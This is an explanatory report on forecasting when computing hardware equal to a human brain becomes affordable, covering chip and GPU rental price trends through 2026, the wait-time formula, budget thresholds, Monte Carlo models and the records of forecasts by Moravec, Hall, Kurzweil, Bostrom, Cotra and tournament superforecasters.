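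Chipmakers spend some of their profit margin on designing the next chip. A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that competition could make Nvidia's chips about ten times better value. Another replied with company accounts, which showed that Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue and $33 billion in operating profit in the year to January 2024, so it could have cut prices a great deal. AMD, which made the best-value card in the essay, had only $0.4 billion in operating profit on $23 billion in revenue, after spending $6 billion on research and development.

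### Is progress accelerating or slowing?

Moravec's chart curves upwards even on a scale where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. In Moravec's account, computing power at a given cost doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He argued that warnings about the end of progress had a poor record. In the mid-1970s, engineers gave detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further. The smallest features were then about 3 micrometres wide, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to etch them. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop these when the need arose. Moravec concluded that such obstacles are overcome when there is enough financial incentive.

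The 2023 essay extends this argument by fitting a curve to Kurzweil's version of the chart, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, and gets a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023. It argues that other researchers measure slower rates because they look at a single technology. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, until another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. On this view, a study of graphics cards alone would show a slowdown even if computing as a whole were accelerating. By 2030, computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper than in 2023 on the curve, but only about 10 times cheaper on an ordinary exponential trend.

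Commenters asked what justified the shape of the curve, which its author had fitted by eye. They also pointed out that transistors cannot become smaller than atoms and that Landauer's limit applies to chips too. The author answered that mass production and cheaper manufacturing can lower prices without better chips. This is true, but only until the price approaches the cost of materials and energy, and a thousandfold fall in seven years would require far more than removing Nvidia's profit margin.

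A former chip designer thought progress was already slower than exponential. He used a Wikipedia price history in which a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next nine years and the one after eleven, or 3, 4.5 and 5.5 years per tenfold gain. The history appears to be a later version of the table that AI Impacts distrusted, so the exact figures are doubtful.

Performance per dollar has grown more slowly since 2023 than the accelerating curve implies. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, it would have grown nearly eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but in Epoch AI's series it grew about 2.5-fold. A new technology might still restore the trend, but the curve cannot be used to predict when such a technology will arrive.

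The case for a continuing slowdown is also weak. AI Impacts' 2017 rate was far below the four-year trend, but AI Impacts found no further slowing within its data and suggested that the two rates might differ because they came from different measures. Epoch AI's two later estimates are faster, and together they support a tenfold gain every six to ten years since about 2006, with AI chips at the faster end. Hall's four-year rate describes the 1980s and 1990s better than the two decades after his book.

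### What AI chips cost to buy and rent

The H100 is the best chip for tracking prices because companies have bought and rented it in large numbers since 2023. Epoch AI estimates it cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out chips, found cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. The purchase price hardly changed in those three years, although much better chips came onto the market.

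Rents fell much further and then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year H100 contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange such contracts, considers them a better guide than posted prices because most rentals are under long contracts. Posted prices stay higher. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, almost 30% above an index of actual transactions. For November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) calculated a median posted price of $3.92 for an H100 without a long-term commitment.

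| Date | Type of price | H100, dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract | 2.70–3.40 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.45–1.95 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.00–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | Transactions | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | Posted, no commitment | 3.92 | Sarı |

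The table's rows use different types of price, so it exaggerates the rise after March. But individual companies also raised their prices. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that on 1 October 2026 the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, and for a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, from $7.85 to $9.50. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found increases at several other providers that month, after cuts in 2025.

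Rental prices for the same chip vary widely between providers. On 5 November, Sarı found the H200, an H100 with more memory, for prices from $2.09 an hour at one small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Averages across several models can also be misleading. Sarı's median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but the group now includes expensive models such as the B300, which nobody could rent in 2024.

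### Why better chips have not made an hour of computing cheaper

An H100 bought for $26,000 and run continuously for three years costs its owner about $1 an hour, before adding servers, buildings, electricity and staff. The rest of the rent depends on what customers will pay. SemiAnalysis reports that H100 rents rose as Blackwell chips became available. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to drop, because the new chips do the same work at a much lower cost.

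Demand grew faster than supply. More people were generating images and video and running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own and use a lot of computing power. Contract prices for some types of memory rose to about four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their parts costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new installations. AI laboratories also renewed the contracts on their old chips, so few of those chips became available to other renters. By March 2026, renters could barely find an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of contract, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

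A shortage can quickly cancel out the savings from a better chip design, as happened with the B200. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that its rent on one index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Its premium over the previous generation, the H200, grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's rent rose from $2.03 to $3.15. A commenter on the 2023 essay puts Blackwell at about 2.5 times the H100's speed, and the H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. At that speed, the arithmetic an H200 does in an hour cost about $0.92 on a B200 in early March and $1.98 six weeks later, close to the $2.03 it had cost on an H200 in early March. Rents have since risen further. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 on 28 November, although by a different measure.

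Better software can push rents up in the same way. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues that if an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, 15 times its market price when he wrote. A reader replied that this confuses the value of the work with the price of the hardware, because competing suppliers would normally drive the rent down towards their costs. But the reader accepted that rents can stay high while shortages of chip-making machines, memory, packaging or electricity prevent suppliers from adding capacity.

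## How a median date for affordable hardware is calculated

A forecaster who has settled on a requirement and on a rate at which hardware gets cheaper still needs a budget and a current price. The date then follows from one formula:

Years to wait = [log10(requirement) − log10(budget × speed per dollar today)] ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The part in square brackets is the gap between the speed the forecaster wants and the speed the budget already buys, measured in factors of ten. A negative answer means the budget would have bought enough speed some years ago.

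### Applying the formula

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, made this calculation with prices from early 2015, when an hour of computing at one FLOPS cost about 10^-13 dollars. A budget of $100 an hour therefore bought 10^15 FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOPS, which is three orders of magnitude more. At four years per tenfold gain, closing that gap takes 12 years, which gives a date of 2027.

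The table repeats this calculation for five requirements. The hourly costs come from Grace, as do the waits that assume a tenfold gain every four years. The last two columns use the slower rates that AI Impacts measured in 2017.

| Requirement in FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Years to wait, 4 per tenfold gain | 10 per tenfold gain | 16 per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | $3 | −6 | −15 | −24 |
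| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 10^18 (spiking neurons) | $100,000 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| 10^22 (ion channels) | $1 billion | 28 | 70 | 112 |
| 10^25 (brain chemistry) | $1 trillion | 40 | 100 | 160 |

Moravec's figure is lower than his usual 10^14 because Grace converted his instructions per second into FLOPS, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom found in existing computers. The conversion lowers the figure by half an order of magnitude, which makes the date two years earlier at the fast rate.

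Disagreements about the brain's computing power matter more when hardware improves slowly. The five orders of magnitude between Minsky's and Kurzweil's levels take 20 years to cross if each tenfold gain takes four years, 50 years if it takes ten, and 80 years if it takes sixteen. A slow rate also moves dates that have already passed further into the past. The −24 in the table would mean that $100 an hour bought Moravec's requirement in 1991, which is far too early, because prices fell much faster in the 1990s than this rate implies.

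The formula also works in reverse, to find the rate of improvement implied by a forecast date. Grace quotes Moravec as writing in 2009 that a home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS and would need 20 or 30 years to close the gap. His requirement was still 100 million MIPS, four orders of magnitude more, so he was assuming a tenfold gain every 5 to 7.5 years. In 1998 he had assumed a much faster rate, a tenfold gain every 3.3 years, and the change moved his date from the 2020s to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown, but Epoch AI's later measurements of 5.8 and 8.2 years are close to Moravec's 2009 rate.

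### Choosing the affordability threshold

The budget in the formula is a judgment about what a buyer would pay, and forecasters have set it very differently. Grace and Hall both use $1 million, while Moravec uses $1,000. AI Impacts starts from a wage of about $100 an hour and calculates the purchase price at which a machine would cost the same per hour. Hardware lasts about three years, so the price is $100 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years, or about $2.6 million.

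The same arithmetic turns any purchase price into an hourly cost. It depends on how many hours the machine works:

| Purchase price | Cost per hour, running continuously for three years | Cost per hour, working 40 hours a week | Years earlier than $1,000, at 4 years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.04 | $0.16 | 0 |
| $1 million | $38 | $160 | 12 |
| $2.6 million | $100 | $420 | 14 |

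A buyer with $1 million can afford a thousand times as much hardware as a buyer with $1,000. That difference equals three tenfold gains, so the date comes 12 years earlier for the richer buyer if each gain takes four years, and 30 to 48 years earlier at the slower rates of 10 to 16 years per gain.

Grace accepts Moravec's principle that humanlike machines must cost less than humans to make economic sense, but not his $1,000 figure. A $1,000 brain that worked only 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, and Grace thinks it could earn at least several hundred times as much. A machine could therefore cost far more than $1,000 and still be cheaper than an employee. By this reasoning, someone would build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, and probably sooner.

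Grace gets the $1 million threshold by assuming that a machine lasts three years and replaces a person who earns about $50 an hour. To earn that much, the machine has to work 20,000 hours, about three quarters of all the hours in three years. At 40 hours a week, it would earn about $310,000. Assuming continuous work instead of office hours raises the threshold about fourfold, which moves the date by two and a half years at the fast rate. Continuous work seems the more sensible assumption for a computer, provided its owner has enough for it to do.

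Grace's objection is convincing as a point about wages. Moravec made a better case for a low threshold in his exchange with Hanson, arguing that AI needs many people doing trial and error. If so, the relevant price is one that a thousand researchers can each afford. But Moravec's example gave every researcher a $100,000 computer, which is a hundred times his threshold and would bring the date forward by eight years.

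Hall chose $1 million on the grounds that a corporation would pay that much for a good decision-maker. That figure reflects what the AI is worth to its owner, which can differ widely from the wage it replaces. An organisation might pay many times a person's wage for the first working system, because what it learned would help it build cheaper ones. A threshold based on wages is better for predicting when AI could replace workers on a large scale.

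### Median and mean

Using the median or the mean of Hall's three levels gives very different dates. The median, or middle value, is the Moravec level of 10^13.5. The arithmetic mean is (10^11 + 10^13.5 + 10^16) ÷ 3, or about 10^15.5. Kurzweil's figure makes up nearly the whole sum because it is more than 300 times as large as the other two combined. The mean is about a hundred times the median, so using it makes the date eight years later at four years per tenfold gain, and 20 to 32 years later at the slower rates of 10 to 16 years.

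The arithmetic mean of the requirements barely responds to low estimates. If Minsky's estimate had been as low as the speed of a pocket calculator, the mean would still be 10^15.5. The date when hardware reaches the mean is also not the average date. At Hall's rate, hardware reaches the three levels at ten-year intervals, so the average of the three dates is the date for Moravec's level. The arithmetic mean would be useful for estimating the average hardware cost across the three possibilities, because one very expensive outcome dominates that average.

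If the other inputs stay the same, a higher requirement always means a later date, so the median requirement gives the median date.

A median of three numbers depends heavily on which three are chosen. A forecaster could reasonably leave out Minsky's level and use the midpoint, in orders of magnitude, between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. That midpoint is 10^14.75, which gives a date five years later than the original median at Hall's rate. If the forecaster also uses Kurzweil's more recent figure of 10^14 instead of 10^16, the midpoint falls to 10^13.75, and the date is only one year later than the original median.

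A median date should mean that the forecaster thinks hardware is equally likely to become affordable before or after it. The middle of a list of published figures has this meaning only if the forecaster considers them equally credible answers to the same question. Hall's three levels do not meet this condition, so their median is a convenient central value and not really a fifty-fifty estimate.

### Combining uncertain inputs by random sampling

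Forecasters are usually unsure about several inputs, so they can describe each one with a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, puts the values into the formula and records the resulting date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the median is the date that half of the results fall before. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo method.

The table based on Grace's prices can serve as a small example. Suppose that its five requirements are equally likely, and so are its three rates. There are then fifteen equally likely waits:

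- In three of the fifteen, or 20%, hardware was already affordable in 2015.
- The median wait is 28 years, which gives 2043.
- The mean wait is 39 years, which gives 2054, because a few combinations take a century or more.
- The middle requirement and the middle rate, put straight into the formula, give 30 years. This is close to the median but not equal to it.

AI Impacts published a full calculation of this kind in December 2017. It used three ranges:

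- The requirement was 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS, from its comparison of communication in brains and supercomputers. Divided by $2.6 million, this is 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar.
- Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar.
- Performance per dollar grew by 16% to 78% a year, or tenfold every 16 to 4 years.

AI Impacts first combined the extremes of its ranges for the computing requirement and for hardware. With the lowest requirement and the best hardware, 2017 machines were already 7.5 times better than necessary, so at 16% annual growth hardware would have met the requirement 14 years earlier. With the highest requirement and the worst hardware, 2017 machines fell short by a factor of about 430, and closing that gap at the same rate would take 41 years. The resulting range was about 2003 to 2058.

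Both ends of the published range assume the slow rate of price decline, which accounts for most of the range's width. At 78% growth, the same requirements and prices give a range of only −3.5 to 10.5 years, or about 2014 to 2028.

The 41-year figure also depends on the highest requirement, the worst hardware and the slowest growth occurring together, which is unlikely if the three are independent. When AI Impacts sampled from distributions instead of combining the extremes, the range narrowed to −14 to 22 years. With a much wider set of estimates for the brain, the range was −31 to 99 years. The estimated chance that human-level hardware already existed was 20% to 40%.

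AI Impacts gave the narrower estimates of the brain 60% of the weight and the wider ones 40%. It estimated a 30% chance that affordable human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. It did not state a median. If the 45% is spread evenly over the years from 2017 to 2040, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in about 2027.

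AI Impacts said it was not confident in these figures, and the requirement is the main reason for doubt. Its narrow range covers the uncertainty within one method of measuring the brain but not the chance that the method is wrong. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS is below the whole range, and a budget of $2.6 million would have bought that speed by 2019 even with the worst hardware price and the slowest growth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS is far above the range, and the wait would be at least 12 years even with the best price and the fastest growth. The 60% and 40% weights make little sense for anyone who accepts either estimate.

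### Dates for brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing power for a whole-brain emulation. They extrapolated the price of ordinary computers and that of supercomputers separately. Grace lists the results for the three levels of detail that the workshop's participants considered most plausible:

| Level of detail | Requirement in FLOPS | Year on the supercomputer trend | Year on the ordinary-computer trend |
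|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Brain chemistry | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The dates imply a tenfold gain about every 3.6 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. The two trends give dates 23 years apart for spiking neurons and 43 years apart for brain chemistry. A forecaster who knew exactly how much detail an emulation needs would still have to choose between the two trends.

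The earliest of these dates has passed, but the hardware still cost more than $1 million in 2025. At that year's launch price, $1 million bought 500 RTX 5090 graphics cards, with a combined speed of about 5 × 10^16 FLOPS. That is a twentieth of the roadmap's requirement for simulating spiking neurons. At 6.4 years per tenfold gain, the remaining twentyfold gain would take about eight years, which suggests a date of 2033, roughly midway between the two dates in the table. This estimate counts only the cost of the cards.

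Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the separate dates with one distribution. For each of 100,000 scenarios, the model takes these steps:

1. It draws a level of detail, which sets the requirement.
2. It draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely.
3. It draws a random sample of historical computer prices and fits a curve that rises exponentially at first and then levels off.
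4. It finds the year in which the budget buys the required speed on that curve.
5. It draws dates for two other conditions, a scanner that can record a brain in enough detail and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when all three conditions are met.

The median date is 2064. A quarter of the successful scenarios finish by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Hardware is the last condition to be met in 56% of the cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

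These dates include only scenarios in which emulation eventually happens. In 20% of the scenarios, the price curve levels off before any budget can buy enough speed. An earlier version of the model used Nordhaus's price data, and there the share of failures was 51%:

| Price data | Scenarios that never have enough computing power | Median of the rest | Chance before 2040, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
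| Koh and Magee | 20% | 2064 | 2.4% |
| Nordhaus | 51% | 2059 | 10% |

The more pessimistic data give the earlier median because the calculation leaves out scenarios that never succeed. When hardware stops improving sooner, the scenarios with high computing requirements fail, and those that remain tend to need little computing power. If failures count as "never", the median for the Koh and Magee data moves from 2064 to about 2072, and the Nordhaus data have no median date because fewer than half of the scenarios ever succeed. A median date that excludes failures should therefore be reported with the probability of failure.

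In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the shape of the price curve in the earlier version, in which the cost of computing approaches a permanent minimum by about 2040. A curve of this shape produces a minimum whatever the price data show. Sandberg defends some kind of slowdown by arguing that physics limits how much a computer can do with a given amount of energy or matter. But he concedes that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation could afford enormous resources.

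The data cannot show how long the trend will last. In the later version, the computing power that a dollar buys in 2100 has a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 MIPS, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg says the model largely combines the author's own guesses and advises readers to take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

### Price forecasts by Cotra and the 2022 tournament

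Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast in 2020 that extends the formula. It defines the requirement as the total computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with a very large effect on the world economy, rather than the speed needed to run it. It also assumes that the budget grows over time, as companies become willing to spend more on a single training run, and that better algorithms reduce the requirement each year. Both changes add to the effect of falling prices in the formula's denominator, so the gap closes faster.

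Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, forecast several of the same inputs. Of the 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model and left the model's requirement unchanged.

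| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
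| Chance that enough computing is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Operations per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys, not a speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOPS and rents for $1 an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations for a dollar.

Cotra's halving time is equivalent to a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar every 8.3 years, almost exactly Epoch AI's long-run figure for graphics cards. The superforecasters' halving time is equivalent to a tenfold gain every 13.6 years, within AI Impacts' slow range from 2017. Falling prices and rising spending together increase affordable computing power by 0.24 orders of magnitude a year on Cotra's numbers but only 0.11 on the superforecasters', which explains most of the 40-year difference. Slower spending growth contributed more to the difference than slower price declines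 did. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms, but not enough to offset both.

Some of the disagreement about price came from the wording of the question. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to a half of that. Cotra also counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as less precise arithmetic and chips that move data more efficiently. Over the longer term, she put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing, though she considered her hardware prices the least reliable numbers in her report. Some superforecasters had used old data, and so predicted that the cheapest computing in 2024 would cost more than it already did in 2022.

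Both price forecasts turned out too pessimistic. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best graphics hardware provided 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. That was already more than Cotra expected for 2025 and six times what the superforecasters expected for 2024. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar extended Epoch AI's estimate to about 6 × 10^18 for 2025 and judged Cotra's forecast more accurate.

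Cotra's advantage came from a revision she made in 2022. Her original 2020 forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10^17, lower than the superforecasters' figure. She raised it almost tenfold because a newer chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used, and programs were using half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Two of these three changes corrected her estimate of what computing already cost. At the rate of progress she assumed, a tenfold change in the starting price moves the date when hardware becomes affordable by about eight years.

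The long-run halving times are harder to judge because they cover the period to 2050 or 2100. Epoch AI's series for AI chips implies that the price of computing halved about every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, faster than either forecast. But by October 2026, the rental price of H100s was back to about its early 2023 level.

The superforecasters' spending forecast was wrong almost immediately. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by then. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than an algorithm that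 extended the current trend. This supports using a simple trend to forecast prices over a few years, but it is much weaker evidence for a trend that has to hold until 2090.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were fairly close. Her largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% or so she had expected. In total, the effective computing power available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, that would take about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one, a ten-year difference even though the price forecast was nearly right.

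Cotra's model used a distribution for the requirement but single values for the rates of change. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who warned that this made the model overconfident. If Cotra had also sampled the rate of algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates a higher probability, and testing each input's influence might have shown how much the result depended on that rate.

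People still disagree about whether the requirement was the bigger problem. Alexander argues that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A commenter on Hadshar's post kept Cotra's other inputs but used a distribution for the requirement that he found more reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. Hadshar answered that prices and spending hardly affect the date when the requirement is that low, but move it by decades under Cotra's estimates.

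## Forecasts for the years around 2016 and the prices that were reached

J. Storrs Hall's figures for hardware prices imply that $1,000 would buy Moravec's level of computing power between 2015 and 2017. Moravec's level is the middle of Hall's three, so this is also the median date on Hall's scale. The date 2016 is calculated from those figures, and Hall does not give it in his 2006 and 2009 articles. He also gives no median date in the passage of *Beyond AI* that defines the three levels, where he says only that they will be useful later for estimating when to expect AI.

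### How Hall's figures lead to 2016

According to Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, $1,000 buys 0.001 teraops of computing power in 2000, 1 in 2010, 1,000 in 2020 and a million in 2030. Moravec's level of 10^13.5 is about 32 teraops, one and a half orders of magnitude more than the 2010 figure. Hall's figures grow by three orders of magnitude per decade, so $1,000 would buy Moravec's level in 2015.

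*Beyond AI* uses a slower growth rate, 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, and starts from a top-end PC of 2007 with a rating of 11. Moravec's level for human equivalence is 2.5 points higher, so a top-end PC would reach it ten years later, in 2017.

The third calculation uses a price from 2009. In a post for the Foresight Institute, Hall estimated that Nvidia's Tesla processors cost about $2,500 per teraop when installed in a system with enough memory and disk space. His requirement of 10 to 100 teraops therefore cost $25,000 to $250,000. If prices fall by 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, they fall 56-fold in seven years, so the same machines would cost about $450 to $4,500 in 2016. Moravec's level would have cost $79,000 in 2009 and would reach $1,000 after 7.6 years.

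The table shows the dates that follow from each set of figures.

| Hall's figures | Budget | Minsky level | Moravec level | Kurzweil level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 list | $1,000 | 2007 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 2006 list | $1 million | 1997 | 2005 | 2013 |
| 2007 rate | Top-end PC | 2007 | 2017 | 2027 |
| 2009 price, 2007 rate | $1,000 | 2006–07 | 2016–17 | 2026–27 |

Hall himself gave later dates. In the Foresight Institute post on HEPP, he recalled predicting $1,000 machines at Moravec's level for around 2020. He may have been allowing for a top-end PC costing more than $1,000. At his rate, the price falls by a factor of 5.6 between 2017 and 2020, so the dates agree if the PC cost about $5,600. In the other 2009 post, he expected the hardware to cost a few hundred dollars by 2020, or a few thousand at most. That is roughly a hundredfold fall in eleven years, while his rule would give a fall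 of more than five hundredfold.

Hall thought the low end of his price range was realistic in the long run. He argued that once programmers know the algorithms for AI, manufacturers will design chips to suit them, as they already had for graphics. But he did not expect the computing power required to fall much below 10 teraops. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so he thought they would not have evolved unless the extra computing power was very useful.

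### Moravec's dates

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his forecasts changed over thirty years. He first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. He concluded that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of the new single-chip computers within ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such project appeared, and he moved on to cheaper machines and later dates.

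| Forecast made | Requirement, operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Crash project costing billions of dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer costing millions | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

The 1988 forecast comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The table gives the price as he remembered it in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) and again in 2004. In the 1988 book itself, he forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

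Some later summaries mistakenly present these hardware dates as dates for AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. But 2010 was the year by which he expected the supercomputer. In the 1998 preface, he described the 1988 book as forecasting humanlike performance in forty years, which would be 2028.

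Between the two books, Moravec raised the requirement tenfold. He had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Prices had also begun to fall faster, so he could expect a cheaper machine to meet the higher requirement by about the same date. In the 1998 preface, he projects "humanlike competence" in $1,000 computers in forty years, or 2038, about a decade after he expected home computers to be fast enough.

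### Dates from Kurzweil, Bostrom and Schmidhuber

Kurzweil gave two dates for the same machine in 2005. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he used the semiconductor industry's projections and expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. The appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, fits a curve to twentieth-century computers and gets 2023. The curve is

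S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so each tenfold gain takes less time than the one before. The curve passes Hall's Moravec level in 2015 and Moravec's own 10^14 in the second half of 2016. Kurzweil's curve and Hall's figures therefore give nearly the same date for Moravec's level, and Kurzweil's dates were later mainly because his requirement was higher. Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), also by Kurzweil, kept the date of 2020 but doubled the requirement to 2 × 10^16.

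Bostrom predicted the speed of the best supercomputers instead of the price of a small machine. He started from the fastest computer of December 1997, at 1.5 teraops, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's own upper bound of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He expected leading AI laboratories to have similar machines within ten years of the first such supercomputers, or sooner if funding agencies took more interest.

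In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote in *The New AI* that, according to "frequent estimates based on Moore's law", the fastest computers would match brains in raw computing power by 2015.

Supercomputers largely met the forecasts. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and by 2004 the system ran at more than 10 teraops. This met Moravec's 1988 forecast six years early and at a lower price than he had predicted. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 teraops, more than twice the lower of Bostrom's two requirements. In June 2016, China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 93 petaflops, just short of Bostrom's higher requirement.

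### What a brain's worth of computing cost from 2015 to 2017

In 2015, Grace calculated hourly costs ranging from $3 at Moravec's requirement to $1 trillion for an emulation with brain chemistry, assuming the cheapest hardware that AI Impacts knew of. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* gives about $3 per gigaflop (a billion FLOPS) for the best combinations of ordinary processors and graphics chips. Ordinary processors alone cost at least $11 per gigaflop, and rented computing about $160.

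A graphics card released a year later seems far cheaper. Nvidia's GTX 1080 went on sale on 27 May 2016 with a list price of $599 and a speed of 9 teraflops, according to Monroe (2016), in *GTX 1080 Coming May 27th, GTX 1070 Arriving June 10th*. That is less than 7 cents per gigaflop. Nvidia's own version, the Founders Edition, cost $699. In November 2017, AI Impacts estimated that graphics chips cost between 3 cents and $3 per gigaflop, a range that includes both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

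The next table applies these prices to three requirements.

| Hardware | Moravec level, 10^13.5 | Kurzweil level, 10^16 | Spiking neurons, 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest combinations, 2015 | $95,000 | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Ordinary processors, 2015 | $350,000 or more | $110 million or more | $11 billion or more |
| Rented computing, 2015 | $5 million | $1.6 billion | $160 billion |
| GTX 1080 cards, 2016 | $2,100 | $670,000 | $67 million |
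| Graphics chips, 2017 | $950–$95,000 | $300,000–$30 million | $30 million–$3 billion |

Prices cannot have fallen by a factor of 45 between early 2015 and May 2016. The GTX 1080 figure covers only the card and assumes that it runs at its rated speed. If programs reach a tenth of that speed, Moravec's level costs about $21,000 and Kurzweil's $6.7 million, not counting the rest of the machine. AI Impacts' 2015 survey may also have missed some cheap hardware, since a note added later points to other apparently very cheap examples.

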